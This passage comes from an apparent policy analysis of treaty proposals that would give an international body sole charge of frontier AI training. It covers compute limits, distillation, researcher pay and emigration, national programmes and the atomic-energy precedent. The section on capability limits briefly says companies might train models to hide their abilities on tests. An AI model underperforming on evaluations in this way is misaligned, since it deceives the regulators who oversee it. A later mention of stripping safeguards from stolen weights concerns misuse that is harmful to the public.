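Distillation could be a way round this. A developer has a large model (the teacher) write answers and trains a smaller one (the student) to imitate them. Suppose the 100-billion-weight model writes 100 billion tokens to train a 10-billion-weight student. Generating the text takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, and training the student on it takes 6 × 10²¹. Scher and colleagues define a training run by the adjustment of weights and don't mention distillation. The developer would need the inspectors' approval only if generating the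 text also counts, because the total would then pass 10²² FLOP.

The student would also be a new model, so its limit would be 10²⁴, ten times the limit for updating the teacher. A company might therefore improve its products more by training small models on Claude's answers than by training Claude. Negotiators could prevent this by counting all the computation that contributed to a model, including the training of any earlier model whose output it learned from. A student of a frontier model would then be illegal however small it was. But so much text on the web now comes from AI systems that regulators would struggle to apply this rule to ordinary training data.

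### Narrow models and the body's own models

Hausenloy and colleagues say that narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging and fraud detection, would be unaffected. But the cloud providers enforcing the ban would block runs by size, whatever their purpose. The American company EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model ESM3 with just over 10²⁴ FLOP, so the provider would have had to block that run unless somebody had exempted it.

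Scher and colleagues would let the technical body that runs their agreement permit larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing. Research on specific applications would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. Under Forethought's draft, a developer would need approval only above 10²⁷ FLOP, far more compute than any published scientific model has used.

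The companies might have to compete with the consortium in this market. The consortium would start with the same kind of scientific work and share the results among its members, because serving an extra user costs almost nothing. A company that sold protein predictions would be competing with a public laboratory that gave similar results away and had far more computing power.

Companies might also build products on the body's models. Forethought's proposal would let countries in good standing buy internet access to models the body had chosen to release, and trade in products made with them. If the members decided that a country had broken the rules, its firms would lose access and could no longer take part in AI-related trade. The members would also have to approve each release by a two-thirds vote, so a company could not promise its customers a new version by a particular date.

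| Activity | Hausenloy and colleagues | Forethought | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling existing models above the limit | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Spending more computation on each answer | Not addressed | Not addressed | Allowed on monitored chips |
| Further training of existing models | Unclear how to count it | Unclear how to count it | Up to 10²³ FLOP |
| Distilling into a new model | Apparently allowed below 10²⁴ | Apparently allowed below 10²⁷ | Apparently allowed below 10²⁴, with approval above 10²² |
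| Narrow scientific models | Allowed, but unclear for large runs | Allowed, with approval above 10²⁷ | Allowed, with exemptions for some large runs |
| Products built on the body's models | Not addressed | Possible if the body releases or licenses them | None, because there is no sole developer |

### How better methods would move the limit

A fixed limit would become less restrictive every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a training run allowed today would, after t years, produce a capability that now requires gᵗ times as much computation. To keep the permitted capability constant, the body would have to divide the limit by gᵗ.

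Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of 27, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. To hold capability steady, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A sixfold yearly gain would compound to a factor of 216.

| Yearly gain | What 10²⁶ FLOP would be worth after three years | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
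|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

A company could still carry out a training run almost as large as GPT-4's under the limit in the first row, but DeepSeek-V3 would exceed the limit in the last.

Nobody knows which row is right. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their range was five to 14 months, or yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite the same work for an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Gains measured on large models may also be smaller on the small ones that companies would be allowed to train.

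Past rates may be a poor guide if AI systems do much of the research. Forethought describes a scenario in which political leaders think a 100,000-fold gain within a year is possible. A limit of 10²⁶ would then have to fall to 10²¹, which 16 H100s can reach in less than a day, so a limit on training computation would be almost useless.

The body's mandate would affect how quickly the companies could improve their products. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that greatly reduces the computation needed for general-purpose systems, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. This would make the limit more stable, but it would take away the companies' main way of improving new products. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit instead. They also want the consortium to vet its research before sharing it, because a method that improves small models might make the largest ones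 dangerous, so companies could not count on learning the consortium's best methods.

The limit could fall quickly. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change it immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. The United States and China would then have to agree to keep the change. A company halfway through a training run would need to know whether the old limit still applied to it.

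### Limits on capability

A limit on what a model can do would avoid much of this trouble, because its meaning would not change as methods improved. It would also suit companies that make large but specialised models. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer such a limit, but they chose to limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

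A capability limit has a serious drawback for a company. The company can calculate the size of a training run before spending anything, but under a capability limit it might spend $500 million on a model and then learn that it could not sell it. If it put the chance of this at one in five, its expected loss would be $100 million, and lenders would probably charge more interest. The problem might continue after the sale, since users sometimes find new prompts that make an old model much better at a task. A model that passed its test in March could fail the same test in September, even though its weights had not changed.

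Companies would also have a reason to make their models do badly on the test. They could leave certain subjects out of the training data, which might be what the regulator wanted, or train the models to hide their abilities. The regulator would have to allow for both, so the tests would probably become longer and more intrusive.

Companies could face limits on both computation and capability. Under Forethought's proposal, approval for runs above 10²⁷ would depend on what the model was learning to do, so companies could get permission for some runs that a limit on computation alone would rule out. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body pause any run above 10²² if the model started to show worrying abilities, so a company could comply with the limit on computation and still have its run paused.

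A law could also classify systems by type. The most dangerous ones are likely to be highly capable, general and able to act without supervision. A company could then comply by leaving out one of these traits, for example by selling a very capable general system that only answered questions. Many companies now make much of their money from systems that carry out whole tasks alone, so giving those up would still cost them a lot.

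### Would a business remain?

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would make new models very cheap to train. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach it. That is about 280,000 chip-hours, or roughly $840,000 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. A firm with 1,000 H100s could finish in 12 days. Thousands of firms and universities could afford to build the most powerful model the law allowed, so the frontier companies would have little advantage beyond their data, methods and brands. At 10²⁷ FLOP, training would cost about $840 million by the same calculation, and only large companies could compete.

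Prices for a fixed level of ability can fall steeply under that kind of competition. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the price of output from a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. This was largely because developers matched GPT-3.5 with much smaller models, some of which would have been legal under a limit of 10²⁴.

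Nobody outside the body could lawfully train a replacement for the existing frontier models. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, it would be a little over six years before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match what 10²⁷ FLOP produces today. With a sixfold yearly improvement, the wait would be just under four years. If the body kept lowering the limit to cancel out these gains, no outside competitor would ever catch up. A company allowed to keep selling an old frontier model might therefore benefit from a falling limit, which would mainly hurt firms that had never trained one.

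Demand for such models would probably last for some time. In May 2026, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them, according to *Jaime Sevilla*, Epoch AI's page on its chief executive's work. The chips that companies now use for training could help meet that demand. There is also some evidence that customers stay attached to older models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying subscribers within days, though the complaints may have come from a small group who liked GPT-4o's manner. Companies rarely publish revenue by model, so it is hard to tell how much they earn from products that are no longer their best.

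Several companies would still be selling similar models, and free ones such as DeepSeek-R1 would limit what they could charge for simpler work. Prices might still hold up while computing power was scarce. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China could cap the number of AI chips made each year at enough to replace old chips and modestly expand the total supply. This would keep computing power scarce and protect the companies that already had plenty of it.

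Investment would fall much further than sales. Investors have been paying for the next model, and by the calculation above, about 80% of Anthropic's offer price depends on models it has not yet built. They might still pay for data centres to run existing models, because those models already have customers. But they would have little reason to pay for large research teams whose results the company could not use. A company that stopped training frontier models would save a lot of money, and could become profitable quite quickly if its suppliers released it from computing contracts it no longer needed.

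The companies' prospects would depend largely on what the body did with its own models. If it kept them for research, the companies' existing frontier models would remain the best available and could bring in revenue for years. If it sold access to something much better, customers would leave, and the companies would have to become distributors of the body's models. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to build that business before their own models became obsolete.

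## Would the researchers join, leave the field or go abroad?

Researchers could start looking for other jobs as soon as a ban seemed likely, while shareholders and suppliers would have to wait for the treaty's terms. Someone who trains large models at Anthropic today could apply to the international body, stay and work on smaller models, leave AI, or move to a state or group outside the mandate. Governments would worry most about people who moved, because they could help others build what the treaty forbids.

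### Pay before and after a ban

Frontier companies pay researchers far more than governments do. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, on top of salaries. Anthropic was advertising research jobs at base salaries of roughly $300,000 to more than $500,000, plus shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. An employee who received $500,000 of shares at that valuation would have held shares worth about $4 million at the November 2026 offer price, less some dilution.

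Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $197,000 a year. The United Nations bases its professional salaries on those of the American civil service, which it treats as the best-paying national one, and aims to pay about 15% more after tax. The international body could set a higher scale of its own, as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund do. Under the contractor model, it could avoid these pay limits because the researchers would still work for a company.

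A ban would also reduce what the companies could pay researchers. Suppose a researcher at Anthropic earns a salary of $400,000 and receives $1 million a year in shares, valued at the offer price. If the shares fell by 80%, in line with the earlier estimate, the researcher's yearly pay would drop from $1.4 million to $600,000. A public salary of $200,000 would then be a third of what Anthropic paid, instead of a seventh. Anthropic might also not want to keep the job.

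Some researchers would no longer need a salary. Newly listed companies usually stop employees from selling shares for up to six months, so many of Anthropic's staff could probably sell by the middle of 2027. Somebody with $10 million could work for the body out of interest, or could just as easily retire. The body might require recruits to sell their shares, since Hausenloy and colleagues propose screening them for conflicts of interest. American law lets federal officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell assets to avoid such conflicts, and Congress could extend that to the body's American staff.

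The body could probably afford to match companies' pay. Three thousand researchers at $1 million each would cost $3 billion a year, a small fraction of Anthropic's computing bill. It would be harder to persuade parliaments to pay researchers more than twice the American president's salary. Some researchers would accept less. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests frontier models, has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, yet it recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. But the institute is small, and its staff can still take part in the wider field.

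### Life in a secure laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues want their consortium to be among the most secure facilities on Earth. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". The paper cites as a precedent the monitoring of nuclear scientists' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. Each group would know only its own part of the research. Anyone who revealed classified information could go to prison. A non-compete clause with no stated time limit would keep former staff out of similar AI projects.

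The non-compete clause could deter researchers more than the salary. Frontier training outside the consortium would already be illegal in the member states, so the clause would mainly affect lawful AI jobs below the threshold. A 30-year-old who joined, disliked the work and left after three years might have to find another profession. The body could limit the restriction to about a year and pay people while it lasts. Google DeepMind has reportedly done this in Britain, where some departing staff spend up to a year on full pay before they can join a competitor.

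Belfield thinks the requirements of the highest levels of security are "likely to severely impact recruitment and retention" at AI companies and to slow their research. Staff at many American government sites work in small, sealed, windowless rooms, which he compares to shipping containers, and cannot bring in their own phones. They may have to do without tools such as Slack and Zoom, and may need permission to attend a conference abroad. Vetting can cover their finances, sexual preferences and drug habits.

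Rules on nationality would exclude many good candidates. Belfield notes that some government sites require staff to be citizens, or even native-born, and to have no close friends or relatives in hostile states. The think tank MacroPolo studied the researchers behind the strongest papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A purely American project with strict rules could lose a large part of that workforce. An international body could admit more of them, but Bostrom points out the difficulty of keeping secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.

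Forethought expects an international project to recruit better than a purely American one. It argues that the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project, and that they would be more willing to accept arduous security if the project were international. Researchers from other countries might also be nervous about helping the United States become wholly dominant. This is plausible, especially for the foreign researchers. But most recruits would compare the body with a company, and it would be harder for the body to compete with companies than with an American project. The United States also holds 52% of the equity in Forethought's own design, so someone who objects to working for the American government might not see much difference between an international project and an American one.

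The body's monopoly would be its best recruiting argument, because researchers could not lawfully do frontier work anywhere else. It could be selective, but the people it rejected might become dangerous if they took their skills abroad. Something similar happened in the United States when Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. The government then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

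### Smaller models or another career

Many researchers would probably be comfortable working below the threshold. They could keep their colleagues, live where they liked and publish their results. Under the lowest proposed limits, they could even do this work at a university. Someone who studies how models work internally would lose relatively little, but an engineer who specialises in making 100,000 chips train one model would have much less to do. People who look for ways to train models with less compute would also have much less to do if the treaty restricted their research, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would.

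Other researchers would leave AI for trading firms, biotechnology or something unrelated. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. Thousands of scientists and technicians emigrated or took up new careers in Russia outside science. Such career changes help a government that wants to stop dangerous research, though the country loses scientists.

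American universities are a more recent example of how quickly researchers can change their plans. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) describes a survey of 916 scientists soon after a new administration took office in January 2025. About 66% recalled being likely to stay in academia six months earlier, but only 44% still were by March. Around the same time, three-quarters of American researchers who answered a *Nature* poll were considering moving abroad, according to Scientific American. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a poll, and considering a move is much easier than making one. The respondents were also mostly academics facing cuts, while AI staff would have better-paid alternatives at home.

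### What AI researchers have said

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers who had published at one of two leading conferences. The respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies and low trust in national militaries. Using the same survey, Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues found that professional opportunities were the most common influence on where researchers would move, ahead of lifestyle and politics.

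Both results are encouraging for an international body with the world's largest computers. But the survey is old, and people may trust an organisation without wanting to work there, particularly if they would have to work in a windowless room. Low trust in the military also didn't necessarily mean refusing to work on projects it funded. In a 2020 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, about three-quarters of 160 American AI professionals were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department.

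The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026 is the best recent evidence from inside the companies. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026). They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324 signatories.

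The signers were probably a minority, since well over 10,000 people work on AI at these companies. But who they were may matter more than their number. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, and if people like them joined the international body, others would probably follow. However, they asked for the means to slow development if necessary, not for the closure of their employers' main business, and we can't infer from that whether they would work for such a body.

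Signing also carried fairly little risk. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within about a day, so most signers were not defying their employers. Some were still cautious. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a list of 1,134 signatures copied on the first day, of which 267 were anonymous.

Other open letters indicate what staff might dislike about the body. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* covers a protest against the US Department of War pressing AI companies to drop some of their ethical limits. The body could face similar protests if it supplied its members' armed forces. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes a 2024 letter in which current and former staff complained that confidentiality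 agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. People who worry about safety are among the most likely to join the body, where they would have to sign much stricter agreements. Belfield suggests strong protection for internal whistleblowers, which might help.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Western governments faced a more desperate group of experts after the Soviet collapse, when weapons scientists had lost most of their income. The usual estimate of a mid-level Russian researcher's pay was $100 a month, according to a report by the US National Academies. In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to pay these scientists for civilian research.

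*Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) explains how the centre worked. Research institutes proposed projects and named the scientists who would work on them. After the Russian government approved a proposal, the funding countries assessed the science, the risk that it might help weapons work and the number of weapons scientists involved. An average project received about $320,000 and lasted 30 months. The centre paid the scientists' salaries directly into their bank accounts, tax-free. By mid-1998 it had funded projects worth nearly $175 million, involving 21,000 scientists and engineers.

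That works out at about $8,300 per person, or nearly seven years' pay at $100 a month, although some of the money would have gone on other costs. Paying 3,000 AI researchers $1 million a year for seven years would cost $21 billion, less than 2% of the estimated price of buying Anthropic at full market value. Governments could therefore reasonably pay researchers to stay even if they didn't buy the companies.

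*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) tested whether such payments worked by surveying 602 physicists, biologists and chemists, about half of whom had received Western grants. Roughly a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. According to the Wilson Center summary, the figure was 12% for scientists with Western grants and 25% for the rest. Scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the others.

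The grants may not explain the whole difference, because Western funders could have chosen people who already had better prospects. Russia's atomic energy ministry also kept the survey out of its institutes, so it missed many of the scientists who mattered most. Still, the difference is large. The conference paper *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that Russian grants did not reduce people's willingness to go, so contact with foreign colleagues may have mattered as well as money. An AI programme might benefit from joint projects with the international body, even for people who had failed its security checks.

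Auditors had trouble finding out what the money bought. The National Academies cite a 1995 audit which warned that scientists might still be doing weapons work, because the centre did not always pay for all their time. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, examined projects in a similar US Energy Department scheme and found that more than half of the about 6,450 scientists involved did not claim any weapons experience. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* notes that some were too young to have worked on Soviet programmes. If governments offered frontier AI researchers $1 million a year, many people outside the field would also claim to qualify.

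The Moscow centre also started slowly, because a dispute between Russia's president and parliament held up its first projects until March 1994, sixteen months after the agreement. AI researchers would not wait that long. Annual spending on projects later fell from $74.4 million in 2003 to $26.2 million some years later, according to Space Daily, as donors turned to other countries and the financial crisis reduced their budgets. The centre moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. ISTC's *Fact Sheets* reports that it had supported more than 76,000 scientists by the end of 2017, and no longer lists Russia as a member.

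AI researchers would have different reasons for leaving. Few would be poor, so money alone might be less effective at keeping them. Some might go abroad out of loyalty to another country, out of anger at the ban, or to keep building the largest models. A grant for small experiments would not satisfy the last group, but a job at the international body might.

### What states could forbid

Contracts would be a weak way to keep people. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, enforces almost no non-compete clauses against employees. China enforces them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. Even an enforceable clause only delays people. Taiwanese courts barred the chip engineer Liang Mong-song, who had left TSMC, from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he joined SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and helped it begin producing a much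 more advanced generation of chips about two years later.

Secrecy laws are stronger, at least against people who take files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. But federal trade-secret law does not let a court bar people from a job merely because of what they know. Congress could treat training methods like nuclear weapons designs, which American law makes secret even when a private person works them out. The government could then punish a former employee for explaining a method to a foreign laboratory. Such a law would probably face a free-speech challenge, and it would come too late for methods that thousands of people already know.

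Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China. The term includes citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, and anyone in the United States. They could still travel to China, but American equipment makers pulled their staff out of some Chinese factories within days. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 Chinese chip companies. One of the best known, Gerald Yin of the equipment maker AMEC, later became a Chinese citizen again.

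A similar rule for frontier training would apply to American researchers anywhere in the world. It would not cover a French or Chinese citizen who had worked at OpenAI, gone home and given up American residence. Each member state would therefore need its own version, and citizens of non-members would still be free to help their own governments. Forethought suggests that other countries could use the same power more aggressively, by threatening to ban their citizens from American AI projects unless the United States agrees to an international one.

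China has reportedly gone further by requiring people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad. Bloomberg reported this in May 2026, though Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). Beijing has held the passports of some academics and state employees for years, but restrictions on private-sector AI staff are new, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026). The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* mentions advice from March 2025 that AI executives should avoid the United States, partly for fear that American companies would hire them.

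Democracies would find this hard to copy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has only signed, gives everyone the right to leave any country. Governments may restrict that right when national security requires it, but the committee that monitors the covenant says that knowing state secrets is not enough by itself. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for refusing a passport to a man who had learned secrets at a rocket company. American law does allow some restrictions on individuals. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents.

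A general travel ban on AI researchers would be much harder to defend, and rumours of one would give people a reason to leave early. But many researchers might accept narrower limits. The Wilson Center reports that most of the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

### What an expert could do without large computers

A researcher who left would still need somewhere to train a model. Lennart Heim, a computing researcher cited by Hausenloy and colleagues, estimated in 2023 that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train the best models of the day. Belfield expected the largest training runs possible by 2030 to need the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips.

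At the speeds used earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 280 million H100-hours, so a group with 1,000 H100s would need 32 years. If a former Anthropic researcher brought methods that cut the computation tenfold, the group would still need more than three years. A state with 100,000 H100s could finish in about 117 days without those methods and 12 days with them. The researcher would therefore be a much more serious problem in a state with its own large data centres than in a small company.

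This knowledge would also lose its value. If training methods improved threefold a year, a tenfold advantage would equal about two years of progress, and other developers would eventually find similar methods themselves. A treaty that slowed research outside the international body would keep a departing researcher's knowledge useful for longer.

Someone who stole a model's weights would be more dangerous than someone who left with only knowledge. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which would fit in the memory of about 30 H100s, and a small company could afford that many. With stolen weights, a criminal group could run a model it could never have trained, and a specialist could remove many of its safeguards with a little further training. The model might also do some of the work of the experts the group lacked. The body therefore has good reason to keep its strictest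 conditions for the relatively few people who can reach the weights, and to let its other researchers work under more ordinary ones.

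## What would happen to national AI programmes?

A government can close an AI company by passing a law, but no outside body can do the same to a country's own programme. If China signed the treaty and then kept training large models in a state laboratory, the other members could protest, impose sanctions or threaten force. They would have little chance in court, because the International Court of Justice hears a dispute only when both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The People's Republic of China has never accepted it generally, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. The treaty could give the court jurisdiction over this one subject, but the Security Council enforces the court's rulings, and China and the United States can each veto enforcement. States can also leave treaties. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty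 in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

A state programme may also be secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then expanded its work on them, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that looked civilian. A frontier training run would be harder to hide because of its size. But outsiders could not easily tell what a data centre on a military base was running, and few governments would let foreign inspectors in.

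Compensation would also be less effective with governments than with companies. Anthropic's shareholders might accept payment for their shares, but a defence ministry that gave up its AI programme would want to know that its enemies had given up theirs.

### The programmes in 2026

The American government buys frontier models and, as far as outsiders know, does not train its own. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how this relationship had changed by June 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers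 working inside the agency. An executive order in June invited, but did not require, companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. An exclusive mandate that ended Anthropic's frontier work would therefore also end part of the American military's supply of frontier models.

China's arrangement is closer to the American one than many people in Washington assume. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing steers its AI companies and doesn't much need to own them. It can direct state firms to build computing centres, decide who gets the capacity, require companies to register their models and place large orders. A takeover might drive away the engineers who make a company like DeepSeek useful. The article finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work. This may understate their involvement, since Reuters reported in October 2025 that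 Chinese military tenders mentioned DeepSeek's models, though buying a company's model is very different from running a weapons laboratory.

Other governments have smaller programmes, and most depend on private firms. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models and dropped two after tests in January 2026. India subsidises chips for local developers, including Sarvam, which presented a model with 105 billion weights in February 2026. Japan reportedly plans to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a domestic model with a trillion weights. The European Union wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. France's armed forces signed an agreement in January 2026 to use Mistral's models. The Gulf states have concentrated on hosting data centres. Abu Dhabi is building a campus meant to draw five gigawatts, with OpenAI among its tenants. In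 November 2025 the United States approved the sale of Nvidia's newest chips to an Abu Dhabi company and to Saudi Arabia's Humain, up to 35,000 for each.

The threshold determines whether a treaty would affect these smaller programmes. Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is nearly four times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest but only about 1/260 of Forethought's limit of 10²⁷. Even a Japanese model that used all of its trillion weights on each of 20 trillion tokens would need only 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the higher limit, then, only the United States and perhaps China would give up something they already do.

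Those two governments have begun to talk about frontier AI, but neither has proposed handing its frontier work to a common body. Their presidents discussed a dialogue on frontier models in Beijing in May 2026, and The Cairo Review expected it to help manage crises, with little prospect of arms control. Axios reported in September that they had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The reporting channel would be useful whether or not anyone stopped training frontier models.

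### What governments would get for joining

Forethought's draft treaty sorts countries into three groups.

| | Members | Non-members in good standing | Countries not in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | In proportion to equity | None described | None |
| Profits | In proportion to investment, plus the benefits of good standing | A share of the 10% of equity reserved for them | None |
| The body's models | Access to released models | Access to released models | None |
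| Frontier chips | May buy them | Not among the listed benefits | None from members |
| Trade in AI products | Yes | Yes | No |

Members would also promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing, and to give those countries a fair share of any resources that AI makes newly valuable. In return, those countries would keep to the training limit and not attack members.

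Suppose the body earned $100 billion in a year and paid all of it out. Half of the reserved 10% would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. With 193 countries in good standing, each would receive about $26 million plus 61 cents per inhabitant. Kenya, with some 57 million people, would get about $61 million a year. The sum is modest, but it would be a good deal for Kenya, which has no frontier programme to give up. A company trying to escape the mandate might offer more than that for permission to build a data centre. If Kenya accepted, however, it would lose access to the body's models and the right to trade in AI products, and the data centre would be useless anyway without imported chips. Most governments without a programme would probably find such an offer easy to refuse.

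China would receive about $880 million on the same assumptions, while the United States, with 52% of the equity, would receive $52 billion. China could join as a member and buy more equity. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make China more likely to join. But the United States and the other founders would together hold 67% of the equity, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. If they agreed, they could outvote China even if it had bought all of the 23% on sale. They could declare another country in breach of the treaty, decide how to enforce it, or amend it. Half of the computers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and only the founders' leaders would have access to the switches that shut the computers down.

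The right to buy advanced chips is a more serious offer, because the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. China would still have to stop its own frontier training first and then trust its main rival not to change the terms. The threat of being cut off is also weaker against China because it has spent years building its own chip industry in case this happened.

The United States would give up less than it appears to, since it could decide most questions alone, and it would share the cost with its allies. Forethought thinks some allies could push it into joining by threatening to withhold chips or the machines that make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines. Forethought concedes that such threats seem far-fetched today, but argues they would become more credible if political leaders believed AI was about to transform the balance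 of power. It thinks leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet, in which case the main attraction of joining would be sharing the cost.

Belfield would leave China out of the allied partnership. He writes that merging it with adversaries' projects "seems unlikely", because their staff might steal its models. China's programme would continue on whatever chips it could make or buy, and the partnership would try to reassure Beijing. It could share edited safety tests, give notice of large training runs, and accept inspections like those in the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. In Belfield's analysis, an adversary that expects to lose the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten sanctions, cyberattacks or worse. Reassurance makes negotiation more attractive.

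America's allies would be giving up their programmes for a partnership in which Washington made the main decisions, and they have some reason to be wary. As Belfield notes, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States shut them out after the war. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Belfield suggests that allies could threaten to start a project without the Americans, using Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from France and Scandinavia. But Japan and South Korea could hardly join such a project while they rely on the United States for their defence.

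Hausenloy and colleagues expect countries to join for the economic benefits and the greater safety, even if the consortium never lets them see its research. Poorer countries would gain some influence over a technology that a few foreign companies now control. The paper also suggests a neutral site, such as Singapore, which would suit China better than a set of data centres in America and allied countries. A government with no AI programme would be better off than it is now. A leading state could already get the economic benefits alone, so to join it would have to believe that its own AI training was dangerous to itself. China would also have to believe that the Americans had stopped theirs. The paper does not mention military programmes.

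### The plan for atomic energy

Governments have considered an exclusive international mandate once before, for atomic energy. In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed giving an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, sole charge of everything in the field that could lead to a bomb. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson chaired the government committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal chaired the five consultants who wrote it. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, and two executives, one from Monsanto and one from General Electric.

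The consultants defined an activity as dangerous if it solved one of three problems: getting uranium or thorium, turning it into material that could explode, and making that material into a weapon. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits and run the mines, refineries and large production plants. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and eventually generate electricity with "denatured" fuel, which the Authority had mixed with other material to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought about half of all atomic electricity would come from the Authority's own plants and half from these safer ones. They expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as knowledge grew, much as later writers expect a limit on training runs to move.

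The consultants first considered relying on inspection alone, but rejected it. A uranium mine looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation. The Authority's own researchers would also make better inspectors than outsiders, because they would know what was newly possible.

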